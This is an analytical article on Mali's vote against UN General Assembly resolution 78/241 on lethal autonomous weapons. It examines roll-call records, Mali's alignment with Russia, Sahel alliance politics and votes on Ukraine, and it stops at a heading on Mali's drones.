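# Mali's vote against UN resolution 78/241 on lethal autonomous weapons

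## What the resolution asked for and how states voted

On 22 December 2023 the United Nations General Assembly adopted resolution 78/241, its first on lethal autonomous weapons, by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Mali voted against it, along with Belarus, India and Russia. Mali had also voted against the draft seven weeks earlier in the Assembly's disarmament committee, but it voted for the follow-up resolution a year later. Its government has given no known explanation of the 2023 vote, so every account of its motive is inferred from other evidence.

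Lethal autonomous weapons systems are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) similarly defines them as systems that select targets and apply force based on sensor processing rather than human inputs. The group notes that such weapons have existed for years, but within narrow limits of type, place and duration. States have not agreed on a definition, and the wording of resolution 78/241 reflects that. The word "lethal" is in the title but missing from several paragraphs, which annoyed some delegations.

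### From committee to plenary

Disarmament drafts go first to the General Assembly's First Committee, which covers disarmament and international security and includes all 193 member states. *General and complete disarmament* (UN General Assembly, 2023), the committee's report to the full Assembly, or plenary, describes three phases of work in 2023: a general debate, then thematic discussions, then votes on all the drafts between 27 October and 3 November. Austria submitted the draft on autonomous weapons on 11 October. Any delegation may request a separate vote on a single paragraph, and delegations did so for eleven paragraphs of this draft. A delegation may also give an explanation of vote, a short statement of its reasons, but is not required to. The committee recommends the drafts it has approved to the plenary, where the same 193 states take the final vote.

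The General Assembly took up most of that year's drafts on 4 December, but it postponed this one so that its budget committee, the Fifth Committee, could review the cost. The United Nations' press summary of that day's meeting, *General Assembly Adopts 56 First Committee Texts*, lists it among six texts postponed for this reason. The United Nations put the 2024 cost of all six at just over $1 million. The Assembly returned to them on the afternoon of Friday 22 December.

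Divided votes on disarmament texts are not unusual. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the Assembly has voted on most of them each year since 2017 instead of adopting them by consensus.

A resolution of this kind also binds no one outside the UN's own offices. Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can make recommendations to states, while the Security Council has the power to impose obligations on them. Within the UN, the Assembly can give the Secretary-General a task, approve a budget and set its own agenda. No state has a veto in the Assembly, so Mali's vote had no prospect of stopping the text, and a vote in favour would have committed Mali to nothing. The vote was therefore a signal with little practical consequence either way, which is a reason for caution in inferring a motive from it.

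### The four operative paragraphs

The UN General Assembly's resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), is two pages long. Nine preambular paragraphs set out background and concerns, and four operative paragraphs state what the Assembly decided.

In the first operative paragraph, the Assembly stresses the "urgent need" for the international community to address the challenges that autonomous weapons raise, "in particular through" the Group of Governmental Experts, which conducts the existing talks in Geneva. The Assembly urges action but sets no deadline or method.

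In the second paragraph, the Assembly asks the Secretary-General to collect the views of member and observer states on these weapons, on how to address concerns about them, and on the role of humans in the use of force. The Secretary-General is then to submit a substantive report to the next annual session, with those views in an annex.

The third paragraph also requires the Secretary-General to invite views from international and regional organisations, the International Committee of the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry, and to include them in the annex. The fourth places "Lethal autonomous weapons systems" on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2024.

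The resolution banned nothing and opened no negotiations on a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. On 5 October 2023 the Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had jointly appealed to states to negotiate one by 2026, but the Assembly did not adopt that goal. Stop Killer Robots welcomed the text in *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) but conceded that it stopped short of a call for negotiations. The United States' vote is probably better evidence of how little the text demanded, because its delegation voted yes even though it told the Assembly's First Committee that the time was not right to negotiate a binding instrument.

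The preamble is worded a little more strongly. In it, the Assembly affirms that international law applies to autonomous weapons systems and expresses concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of these weapons, including to non-state armed groups. The Assembly also acknowledges that new technologies might in some circumstances help protect civilians.

### Geneva or New York

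Much of the disagreement over requesting a report was about where states should discuss autonomous weapons. They have done so in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The CCW's parties decide by consensus, so a single country can reject a proposal that every other country accepts. Human Rights Watch blames this rule for the lack of results and accuses a handful of major military powers of having used it repeatedly to block treaty negotiations. No state has that power in the General Assembly, which includes every UN member. Only about two thirds of UN members have joined the CCW.

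On 1 November, delegations debated whether the United Nations should also take up the subject, as recorded verbatim in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023). Russia called the expert group "the only and best forum" and accused the sponsors of trying to undermine it by moving the subject to the United Nations. India objected that parallel mandates would duplicate effort. China and Israel, which both abstained, also warned against a second track. Egypt disagreed, complaining that the Geneva talks had made minimal progress because some states believed they could keep their technological dominance. It wanted the work done under the UN. Indonesia valued the draft for bringing in states outside the CCW.

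Brazil, which had chaired the expert group in 2022 and 2023, voted yes and thought the group could benefit from the views of a wider audience. But it also pointed out that observer states, the International Committee of the Red Cross and non-governmental organisations already take an active part in the Geneva talks, which weakens the complaint about exclusion.

The expert group in Geneva had made some limited progress. It agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019 and, as Japan reminded the committee, reached consensus in 2023 that states must not use these weapons if the weapons cannot comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Arguably, this consensus mostly restated existing law.

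A preference for keeping the talks in the CCW in Geneva did not decide how a state voted. The United States, Australia, Japan, Poland and South Korea all defended the CCW as the right place for the talks and voted in favour. The reference to the expert group in the first operative paragraph made that easier. Türkiye acknowledged that the sponsors had amended the draft to emphasise the CCW's role, but it still saw a risk of a competing process and abstained. A state that shared Russia's view of the forum could therefore vote yes, abstain or vote no, so that view alone would not explain Mali's vote against the resolution, even if Mali held it.

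On 17 November 2023, between the two votes on the draft, the CCW's parties agreed to continue the Geneva process, meeting for up to 20 days across 2024 and 2025 to formulate elements of an instrument, "without prejudging its nature". The dispute over forum that began in the Assembly with the vote on resolution 78/241 has also continued. Russia's suspicion that the subject would spread to New York had some basis, since the next resolution provided for talks there open to all states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). The coalition's *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) describes a third text, a year later, in which states asked the CCW to complete its elements of an instrument, with a view to future negotiations.

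### The two votes

Austria put the draft forward with 42 co-sponsors. Only two of them, Cabo Verde and Sierra Leone, were African. The committee approved it on 1 November by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions.

| | First Committee, 1 November 2023 | Plenary, 22 December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 164 | 152 |
| Against | 5: Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | 4: Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
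| Abstaining | 8: China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | 11: the same eight, with Madagascar, Niger and South Sudan |
| Not voting | 16 | 26 |

The yes vote fell from 164 in committee to 152 in the plenary mostly because of absences rather than lost support. The UN General Assembly's roll call for the plenary shows no vote for 26 states, 13 of which had voted yes in committee. Only two states, Madagascar and South Sudan, went from yes to abstention. Three others, Gambia, Grenada and Seychelles, voted yes in the plenary after casting no vote in committee, and Gambia had already told the UN secretariat that it had meant to vote in favour the first time. The 26 include five of the draft's sponsors, Antigua and Barbuda, the Bahamas, Belize, Fiji and Sierra Leone, and it seems unlikely that all five had turned against the text.

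The late date is the likelier cause, since attendance seems to have fallen just before the holidays, whatever the subject. The totals in the United Nations' *First Committee list of draft proposals for the 78th session* (2023) allow a rough check. The Assembly voted on five of the postponed drafts on 22 December, and each drew 8 to 12 fewer yes votes than it had in committee. Yes votes rose for two drafts that the committee had approved at the same meeting as this one but that the plenary took up on 4 December. The text on cluster munitions went from 139 to 148, and the text on anti-personnel mines from 161 to 170.

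Niger was the only opponent to change its vote, from no to abstention, which left Mali as the only African state to vote no in the plenary. Five of Mali's seven neighbours (Algeria, Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire, Mauritania and Senegal) voted for the resolution, while Guinea did not vote and Niger abstained. Of the states that opposed the resolution or abstained, Human Rights Watch named China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye, but not Mali, as heavy investors in military artificial intelligence and related technologies for autonomous weapons.

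### Mali in late 2023

Mali was then under military rule and at war. Army officers had overthrown President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta in August 2020, and in May 2021 Colonel Assimi Goïta removed the civilian-led transitional government that followed and took the presidency. In September 2023 the authorities postponed the presidential election due the next February. Relations with France, the former colonial power, had broken down. French troops, who had fought jihadist groups in Mali since 2013, left in August 2022, while the government turned to Russian forces for help. In June 2023 the government told the UN peacekeeping mission, there since 2013, to leave. The Security Council ended the mission's mandate that month, with withdrawal due by the end of the year. The army was fighting affiliates of al-Qaeda and Islamic State, and from August 2023 it was also fighting the mainly Tuareg separatists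 of the north again, who had signed a peace agreement with an earlier government in 2015. Peacekeepers left Kidal, a separatist stronghold in the north, on 31 October, the day before the First Committee voted on autonomous weapons, and the army took the town two weeks later. The mission's departure was nearly complete when the plenary voted in December. The UN General Assembly's *General Assembly official records, 78th session* (2023) show that the mission's financing was on the agenda of the same meeting.

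## What the official record shows about Mali's vote

Before the First Committee voted on the whole draft on 1 November 2023, it held separate votes on eleven of the thirteen paragraphs, and Mali took part in all of them. A delegation can oppose every paragraph, abstain throughout or single out particular passages, so these votes are a better guide to what Mali objected to than its final vote against the draft.

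The table shows the votes of the five states that opposed the whole draft, taken from the UN General Assembly's verbatim record of the meeting. Results are in the order yes, no, abstain.

| Paragraph | Subject | Mali | Russia | Belarus | India | Niger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble 1 | International law applies to these weapons | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain | No | Abstain | 148–1–12 |
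| Preamble 3 | Humanitarian, legal, security and ethical concerns | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain | Yes | Abstain | 151–0–11 |
| Preamble 4 | Arms race, stability, proliferation | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain | No | Abstain | 149–1–13 |
| Preamble 6 | Work of the Human Rights Council | No | No | No | No | Abstain | 148–5–8 |
| Preamble 7 | International and regional conferences | No | No | No | Abstain | Abstain | 147–4–11 |
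| Preamble 8 | Contributions of organisations and civil society | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain | 152–0–12 |
| Preamble 9 | The Secretary-General's own efforts | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain | 152–0–13 |
| Operative 1 | Urgent need to address the challenges | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain | 154–0–12 |
| Operative 2 | Secretary-General's report on states' views | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain | 150–0–16 |
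| Operative 3 | Views from outside governments | No | No | No | Abstain | Abstain | 152–3–9 |
| Operative 4 | Agenda of the next session | No | No | No | Abstain | Abstain | 154–3–9 |
| Whole draft | | No | No | No | No | No | 164–5–8 |

Mali and Belarus voted as Russia did all twelve times, and no other state did. Niger matched Russia eight times and India six.

Mali's match with Russia on all twelve votes is a little less remarkable than it sounds, because seven of those votes were abstentions and most sceptical states abstained. Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Türkiye abstained on all eleven paragraphs, so each of them matched Russia seven times, and Israel, at least, was almost certainly not following Russia's lead. The four paragraphs that Russia opposed are stronger evidence. Mali opposed the same four, and on two of them Belarus was the only other state to vote no. There are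 330 ways to pick four paragraphs out of eleven, so pure coincidence is very unlikely. But two states with the same objection could pick the same paragraphs without coordinating.

Mali's no vote also seems unlikely to have been a mistake. Delegations that press the wrong button can tell the UN secretariat afterwards, and several did so that day, including Niger on two other drafts. Mali made no correction, and it voted no again in December.

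Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, whose military governments had founded the Alliance of Sahel States that September, had no common position on the draft. Niger abstained on every paragraph and then voted against the whole draft. Burkina Faso voted for the whole draft and for nine of the paragraphs, but cast no vote on preambular paragraphs 6 and 7, both of which Mali opposed. Its delegation may have been avoiding a choice, or its delegate may have briefly left the room.

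### The paragraphs Mali opposed

In preambular paragraph 6, the Assembly acknowledges the UN Human Rights Council's contribution to the subject. India and North Korea also voted against the paragraph. Iran, which abstained, told the First Committee that it supported human rights in principle but thought they did not belong in the committee's texts.

Preambular paragraph 7 does the same for international and regional conferences held outside the UN. Iran complained that one of these events had deliberately excluded some member states. It did not name the event, but it most likely meant the summit on military artificial intelligence in The Hague in February 2023, whose organisers had not invited Russia. Russia therefore had its own grievance against this paragraph, but it is less obvious what Mali's would have been.

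Mali opposed two operative paragraphs, both procedural. Paragraph 3 concerns outside views, and paragraph 4 concerns the next session's agenda. A state that wants to keep discussion of autonomous weapons out of the General Assembly has reason to oppose paragraph 4, but it has at least as much reason to oppose paragraph 2, which requests the report. Russia, Belarus and Mali only abstained on paragraph 2. South Africa also abstained on it, although it supported the draft as a whole, because it thought the report would be expensive and wanted to respect the Geneva process.

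Russia did not explain why it was less opposed to the report than to the agenda item. The three delegations made the same distinction between paragraphs 2, 3 and 4, which is probably the best evidence in the roll calls that they drew on a common source. States are less likely to arrive separately at the same unexplained distinction than at a general preference for Geneva, which many could have reached on their own.

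### Mali's votes on other weapons

At the same meeting, the committee held nine recorded votes on other conventional weapons texts, four of them on whole drafts. Mali voted yes in all nine, while Russia did not vote yes in any of them.

| Draft | Mali | Russia | Belarus | India | Niger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster munitions | Yes | No | Abstain | Abstain | No vote | 139–1–35 |
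| Anti-personnel mines | Yes | No | Yes | Abstain | No vote | 161–1–16 |
| Ammunition management | Yes | Abstain | Abstain | Yes | Yes | 169–0–5 |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Yes | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain | Yes | 155–0–23 |

(Niger later told the secretariat that it had meant to abstain on cluster munitions and on ammunition.)

Russia was the only state to vote no on cluster munitions and on mines. The other five votes were on single paragraphs, mostly in drafts on small arms and ammunition, and Mali also voted yes on these while Russia abstained. That morning, Mali agreed with Russia in all twelve votes on autonomous weapons but in none of the nine votes on other subjects. Belarus sided with Russia more consistently, agreeing with it in seven of those nine.

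Existing treaty commitments explain much of this. Mali has ratified the conventions banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, as well as the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets common standards for arms exports and imports. Russia has joined none of them. Governments routinely vote for resolutions supporting treaties they have already accepted, so it would have been odd for Mali not to. Belarus belongs to the mine ban convention but not to the other two treaties, and the mines text was the only one of the nine it voted for. Even a very close Russian ally therefore tends to vote differently from Russia where it has its own treaty commitment.

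The ammunition text fits this explanation less well. The committee used it to adopt a new framework for the safe storage and handling of ammunition, which Iran and Cuba both stressed was voluntary. Mali voted yes, although it had no earlier obligation to honour and could have abstained along with Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Saudi Arabia and Syria.

That vote also counts against some otherwise reasonable guesses about Mali's objection to the text on autonomous weapons. The ammunition draft set up a larger UN process than Austria's did, with a week of preparatory meetings in New York in 2025 and a two-week meeting of states in 2027. Non-governmental organisations, researchers and industry were to attend as observers. The UN estimated that the process would cost its disarmament office over $2 million in 2025 and more than $3 million in each later year. If Mali disliked new UN processes in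 general, their cost, or the presence of civil society, it had more reason to oppose the ammunition text. Mali may have disliked all these things and accepted them because ammunition mattered more to it. Stray ammunition is a practical problem for an army fighting insurgents, and a UN programme might help with it.

The nine votes show that Mali's delegation did not simply follow Russia on every disarmament question. More plausibly, Mali had settled positions on older weapons, backed by treaties and years of similar votes, but none on autonomous weapons, which were new to the Assembly. A delegation without its own position is easier to persuade and has more reason to adopt another country's. But the votes would look the same if Mali had studied Austria's draft and disliked something in it. The comparison also covers only one meeting, on conventional weapons; the committee dealt with other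 subjects, including cyber security, separately.

### The reasons Russia and India gave

Mali did not explain its vote at the 1 November meeting, either before or after the vote. Its silence means little in itself, because only 17 of the 177 states that voted on the draft explained their position. Of the five opponents, only Russia and India did, and Belarus and Niger were also silent.

Russia spoke first that morning, before any voting had begun. Its delegate said Russia would vote against preambular paragraphs 6 and 7, operative paragraphs 3 and 4, and the draft as a whole, and would abstain on the rest. Every delegation in the room heard this list, and Mali's votes then matched it exactly.

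Russia argued for protecting the Geneva talks, where it said all the leading states in the field take part and humanitarian concerns are balanced against legitimate defence interests. It also called the draft one-sided for dwelling on the risks of autonomous weapons. It said that presentations in Geneva had shown these weapons to be useful for defence, for mine-related tasks and against terrorism, and that they could do some jobs more efficiently than human operators and with fewer errors. It accused the sponsors of giving undue weight to human rights and ethics, and argued that international humanitarian law already applied in full and needed no adaptation. Russia also opposed any legally binding instrument and any moratorium, although the draft proposed neither.

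India spoke after the vote and made a narrower case. It wanted the expert group in Geneva to work towards common definitions. It thought the draft would make this harder by extending the discussion beyond specifically lethal weapons and by using concepts that states had not agreed on, such as "regional stability".

India's votes match its argument fairly well. It was the only state to oppose preambular paragraph 4, in which the Assembly expresses concern about stability, and it did not oppose either of the procedural paragraphs that Russia rejected. India is a useful comparison for Mali because it shared Russia's preference for Geneva and voted against the same draft, but had its own reasons and agreed with Russia on only half the votes. If Mali had worked out its own position, its votes would probably also have differed from Russia's at least somewhat.

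None of these reasons can be attributed to Mali. Russia and India each spoke only for themselves, and Mali did not associate itself with either. The argument about forum also fits Mali poorly. Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), a survey of national positions, lists Mali as attending only one of the eight Geneva meetings on autonomous weapons held between 2014 and 2019. A government can value a consensus forum without sending anyone to it, particularly if it has few diplomats to spare. Still, a state that felt strongly enough about the Geneva talks to vote against a UN report for their sake would probably have attended more of them.

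### What Mali had said before

Mali attended only the first meeting, in May 2014, where it was quite active. Wareham (2014) summarised the discussion in *Report on Activities* for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (now Stop Killer Robots), the coalition she coordinated. Mali's ambassador, Aya Thiam Diallo, was one of four diplomats who helped the French chair run the meeting, and she chaired part of the session on law.

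In its opening statement, Mali said that the subject was becoming unavoidable and asked for a thorough study of definitions, predictability, ethics and law. It promised to engage fully but added that "it's not enough for one country to act". Later it asked what obligations states that develop such weapons had, and whether those states could face sanctions. It also asked about the Martens Clause, a principle in the law of war that "the principles of humanity" still protect people when no specific rule covers their case. Its most critical remark was that these weapons might be unable to discriminate and "could be a step backwards" for the international community.

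According to Wareham, Diallo went further in the closing summary, reporting that weapons that prove unpredictable should be considered illegal and that delegates had debated the need for humans to keep final control over targeting. But Diallo was reporting on the session as its chair, so it is unsafe to read these points as Malian policy. Five participants called for a ban at that meeting, but Mali did not. Wareham grouped Mali's opening statement with those that gave no clear national position.

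These are brief notes by campaigners, and later accounts rely on them. Human Rights Watch cites the 2014 notes when it reports that Mali called the weapons "a step backwards for the international community", but it omits the notes' "could be". The two publications are therefore one piece of evidence, and the notes' more cautious wording is the better one to use. In 2020 Human Rights Watch reported nothing from Mali later than 2014 and did not count it among the 30 states that had called for a ban.

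There is little evidence that the 2023 vote reversed these views. Mali had an elected government in 2014 and a military one in 2023, and the resolution's other opponents had once expressed similar concerns. In 2013 Russia warned the Human Rights Council that autonomous weapons could have serious consequences for society, "including the negating of human life". At the 2014 meeting India argued that states would become more willing to use force, and Belarus feared an arms race and more civilian suffering. All three voted no in 2023, so early expressions of concern were a poor guide to how a state would vote.

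Group statements are no better as a guide to Mali's vote. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries that includes Mali, has called several times since 2018 for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Its members also include India and Belarus, which voted against the resolution as well.

Mali's only known remarks on the subject came nine years before the vote. It may have said more since then. The 2020 survey came out three years before the resolution, and states had another opportunity to explain their votes in the plenary in December 2023. If Mali has put its reasons on record, they are most likely to be in the record of that plenary meeting, in any submission it made to the report that the Assembly requested from the Secretary-General, or in its statements in Geneva since 2020.

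### What identical votes can prove

The roll call is consistent with at least three explanations for the identical votes. Russian and Malian diplomats may have agreed on the votes beforehand. Mali may have copied Russia's votes, either from a list someone passed on or from the Russian statement its delegate heard that morning. Or Mali may have read the draft, formed its own objections and reached the same twelve decisions.

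Of the three explanations, independent agreement seems the least likely, because it is hard to reconcile with the odd treatment of operative paragraph 2, the objection to conferences that had snubbed Russia, and Mali's long absence from the forum it would have been defending. The votes don't distinguish coordination from copying. Russia read out its list in public, so Mali could have followed it exactly without any private contact, which makes the close match weak evidence of coordination.

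Other governments with close relations to Russia did not always vote as it did. Syria's government, like Mali's, relied on Russian forces, but it abstained on every paragraph and on the draft as a whole. North Korea joined Russia in opposing preambular paragraphs 6 and 7 but then abstained on the full draft.

A roll call cannot show who in a government made the decision. The foreign ministry in Bamako may have sent detailed instructions, or it may have told its UN mission to vote with Russia on this item. Small missions sometimes have no instructions on a new and minor subject, so a single diplomat in New York may have made the choice with Russia's list at hand.

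## Ties to Russia, the Sahel alliance and drones as explanations

If a Malian diplomat did vote from Russia's list, an obvious reason is that Mali relied in late 2023 on Russian fighters, Russian aircraft and Russia's seat on the UN Security Council. But Mali had also just founded an alliance with Burkina Faso and Niger, and might have wanted to match their positions. Its army was also using armed drones, which it might have wanted to keep free of new rules.

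### What Mali owed Russia

Fighters from the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, arrived in Mali in late 2021. Mali's new leaders were sceptical of France because they thought its soldiers had been ineffective, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Helping Funnel Military Equipment to Wagner Successor Group in Mali* (2026). Russia also delivered helicopters, Su-25 attack aircraft and L-39 light jets during 2022 and in January 2023. Wagner fighters helped the army take Kidal in November 2023.

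Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, staged a failed mutiny in Russia in June 2023 and died in a plane crash that August. Africa Corps, a force under Russia's defence ministry, then took over most of Wagner's African operations and made them a matter of official relations between states, according to CNS (2025), an American research centre on weapons proliferation. In Mali the two forces coexisted uneasily until Wagner handed over its operations in June 2025. The Sentry's *Doubling Down* (2026) reports that Africa Corps has as many troops in Mali as Wagner had, many of them the same men, but has direct ties to the Russian state. So when Mali voted on autonomous weapons, Russia's defence ministry was starting to replace a private company as Mali's main military partner. That arguably gave Mali's government more reason to please the Russian state, though there is no evidence that it used minor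 UN votes to do so.

Russia had also protected Mali at the UN. In early 2022 it opposed a Security Council measure supporting the sanctions that ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, had imposed on Mali after its coups. Chatham House's *UN vote on Russia invasion shows a changing Africa* (2022) called Russia "probably Mali's closest foreign ally" at that point. On 30 August 2023 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN's own sanctions on people accused of obstructing the 2015 peace agreement. The veto also ended the work of the UN experts who monitored those sanctions and had reported on abuses by Malian forces and their foreign partners.

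The First Committee voted on autonomous weapons nine weeks later. The veto was a large favour, and Mali could easily have returned it by opposing a non-binding resolution. However, no known document or testimony links the veto to Mali's vote.

### Mali's votes on Ukraine

The best-documented measure of Mali's diplomatic closeness to Russia is its voting record on the war in Ukraine. *Behind the Ballots and the Bluster* (Wessel and Deen, 2026), a study for the Dutch institute Clingendael, compiles every country's vote on eleven General Assembly resolutions that Ukraine and its partners put forward between March 2022 and December 2025. Russia opposed all eleven. The table shows how Mali and its two Sahel allies voted.

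| Date | Main subject | Mali | Niger | Burkina Faso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2022 | Russian withdrawal | Abstain | Yes | No vote |
| 24 March 2022 | Humanitarian effects of the war | Abstain | Yes | No vote |
| 7 April 2022 | Suspending Russia from the Human Rights Council | No | Abstain | No vote |
| 12 October 2022 | Russia's annexation of Ukrainian regions | Abstain | Yes | No vote |
| 14 November 2022 | Reparations | No | Yes | No vote |
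| 23 February 2023 | Lasting peace and Russian withdrawal | No | Yes | No vote |
| 11 July 2024 | Safety of nuclear sites | No | No vote | No vote |
| 17 December 2024 | Human rights in occupied areas | No | No | No |
| 24 February 2025 | Russian withdrawal | No | No | No |
| 3 December 2025 | Return of Ukrainian children | No | No | No |
| 18 December 2025 | Human rights in occupied areas | No | No | No |

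Mali moved gradually from abstaining to opposing, though the shift is often dated to February 2023. It had already voted no twice in 2022, on texts that would have penalised Russia and that many other states also disliked. In February 2023 it opposed a general demand for Russian withdrawal, having abstained on similar demands the year before. Only seven states voted no, and Eritrea was the only other African state among them. By the time of the vote on autonomous weapons, Mali had shown that it would join Russia in a very small minority.

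Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, met Goïta in Bamako on 7 February 2023, 16 days before that vote, according to a photo caption in L'Aube's *Mali-Russie* (2026). MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, noted that Mali and Eritrea had both recently hosted Lavrov when they voted against the resolution. But a visit from Lavrov was not enough to secure a vote, since the trip that took him to Mali also included Mauritania, which voted for the resolution, and Sudan, which abstained.

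Wessel and Deen put Mali in a group of five countries "always in favour of Russia", along with Belarus, Eritrea, Nicaragua and North Korea. The label is slightly inaccurate because Mali abstained three times, though its last seven votes were all no.

### Did Russia's friends vote with it on autonomous weapons?

Votes on Ukraine are a poor guide to votes on autonomous weapons, because Russia cares far more about Ukraine. Of the five countries in Wessel and Deen's most pro-Russian group, only Belarus and Mali voted against resolution 78/241. North Korea abstained, and Eritrea and Nicaragua voted for it.

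In *Russia's quest for influence in Africa after the 2022 Ukraine invasion* (2024), the Danish Institute for International Studies looked for a link between Russian support and African votes on Ukraine. It named twelve African governments that received Russian security assistance, weapons or diplomatic backing and had mostly avoided supporting the first six Ukraine resolutions. The institute acknowledged that correlation does not prove causation, but thought the overall pattern strongly suggested a link. Eight of the twelve voted for the resolution on autonomous weapons: Algeria, Burundi, Equatorial Guinea, Ethiopia, Mozambique, Sudan, Uganda and Zimbabwe. Madagascar abstained, the Central African Republic and Guinea did not vote, and only Mali voted against it.

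Russian support, then, did not usually lead states to vote against this resolution. Mali might still be a special case, because few of the other states with Russian support relied on Russian fighters nearly as heavily. The Central African Republic did, and would have been the most useful comparison, but it was absent from the plenary vote and we can infer little from its absence.

The roll call also makes heavy Russian lobbying look unlikely. Russia did lobby before the vote on its suspension from the Human Rights Council, when its UN mission sent other states a confidential letter, later leaked, warning that it would treat even an abstention as "an unfriendly gesture". No such letter about the autonomous weapons draft is known. If Russia had put similar pressure on friendly states, more than four others would probably have voted with it against the draft in committee.

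But Mali might have wanted to please Russia without being asked. DIIS describes such a case in Madagascar, whose president reportedly sacked his foreign minister in October 2022 for voting to condemn Russia's annexations. There was no sign of direct Russian pressure, but the president was hoping for Russian support in an election. DIIS also gives the counterexample of Libya, where Russia backed the commander Khalifa Haftar without affecting the country's votes, presumably because he did not control the government that the UN recognises.

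An agreement rate across all subjects would be of limited use, because African governments and Russia have long agreed on many resolutions for reasons unrelated to Wagner. *Voting Practices of Sub-Saharan States of Africa at the UN General Assembly* (Panin, 2023) compared African states' votes with those of the Security Council's five permanent members, both overall and by topic. Mali disagreed with Russia nine times on other conventional weapons at the same meeting, which shows how much the subject matters.

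Alignment with Russia remains the most plausible of the three explanations, mainly because it accounts for the paragraph votes as well as the final one. Mali probably followed Russia more out of convenience than because of pressure. It had no strong interest in the draft and good reason to be agreeable to Russia, the only government in the room that had read out a complete list of votes.

### Relations in late 2026

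If anything, Mali has become more dependent on Russia since the vote. At least three large consignments of Russian trucks, tanks, armoured vehicles and boats reached Bamako between January and May 2025, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia boosts Mali military support as Africa Corps replaces Wagner* (2026). In October 2026, Diarra's *Mali Buys Russian Trucks as US Says Stay Out* reported progress on a $51 million order for another 350 trucks.

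The fighting has gone badly for both governments. In April 2026 al-Qaeda's local affiliate and Tuareg-led separatists attacked across the country and killed the defence minister, Sadio Camara. Russian forces pulled out of Kidal, and they and the Malian army retook it only on 6 October. allAfrica's *Mali Remains Strategic for Russia Despite Heavy Losses, Investigator Says* (2026) describes leaked Russian death records that list 349 Russian fighters killed in Mali between September 2023 and September 2026. Lou Osbourn, who tracks Russian deployments for the group All Eyes On Wagner, said this was more than a tenth of the force but did not expect Russia to leave.

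There is also friction between Mali and Russia. According to Africa Confidential's *Moscow and Algiers agree that Goïta has got it wrong* (2026), Russian and Algerian officials had agreed a year earlier that the government's demonisation of the northern separatists would fail. Yet after the April attacks Goïta, who had gone into hiding, clasped hands with Russia's ambassador. A basic treaty on relations between the two countries came into force in May. On 30 October 2026 Goïta met Vladimir Putin in Moscow and proposed extending cooperation to intelligence, cyber security and surveillance equipment, according to ActuNiger's *Sommet Russie-Afrique* (2026).

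Any obligation Mali had to Russia in 2023 still held in 2024, so a cooling of relations cannot explain why Mali voted for the follow-up resolution that year.

### The Alliance of Sahel States

Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger signed the alliance's founding document, the Liptako-Gourma Charter, on 16 September 2023, less than seven weeks before the committee vote. The charter is a mutual defence pact whose members treat an attack on the sovereignty and territorial integrity of one as aggression against all. Such an attack was a practical concern because ECOWAS had threatened to use force to reverse the July coup in Niger.

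The charter has nothing to do with autonomous weapons, but a shared attachment to sovereignty could have made the three governments suspicious of the same things. All three had come to power in coups and resented foreign criticism. A draft that praised the Human Rights Council and invited the views of campaign groups might well have irritated them. Niger joined Mali in voting no in committee, which looks like the start of a common position.

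Burkina Faso's support for the draft is hard to reconcile with this. By December the three allies were split, with Mali voting no, Niger abstaining and Burkina Faso voting yes. Their foreign ministers had met in Bamako only three weeks earlier and recommended turning the alliance into a confederation, so they could have agreed on a position. The subject was probably too minor to come up.

Most of the alliance's joint diplomacy came later. The three governments announced in January 2024 that they were leaving ECOWAS, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. In July 2024 they signed a treaty creating the confederation, which made diplomacy one of its areas of common action. In April 2025 all three recalled their ambassadors from Algeria after Algerian forces shot down a Malian drone.

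The three countries were similarly slow to vote together on Ukraine. In February 2023 Mali voted no, Burkina Faso did not vote, and Niger, which still had its elected government, voted yes. They first voted no together in December 2024, a year after resolution 78/241. By then they had their own grievance against Ukraine. A Ukrainian intelligence official had suggested that Ukraine helped the rebels who ambushed Malian and Wagner forces near Tinzaouaten in July 2024, and Mali and Niger had broken off relations with Ukraine in response. Their later votes on Ukraine were therefore not cast purely to support Russia.

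Niger's change of vote also fits poorly with the Russian explanation. A Russian deputy defence minister visited Niger in early December 2023 and signed a military cooperation agreement, so Niger was building closer ties with Russia just as it stopped voting the same way. Niger has given no known reason for the change, and a different delegate or different instructions could account for it.

Mali was the only one of the three Sahel alliance countries with a large Russian force in 2023, and the only one to vote no both times. That pattern fits dependence on Russia better than loyalty to the alliance, but three countries are too few to be sure. The Russian military presence has since spread unevenly. C4ADS (2026), a research group that tracks illicit networks, found that Russian military-linked aircraft flew more often to Burkina Faso than to Mali in 2025 and the first half of 2026, and seldom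 to Niger. Osbourn put the Russian force in Niger at only about 200.

### Mali's drones

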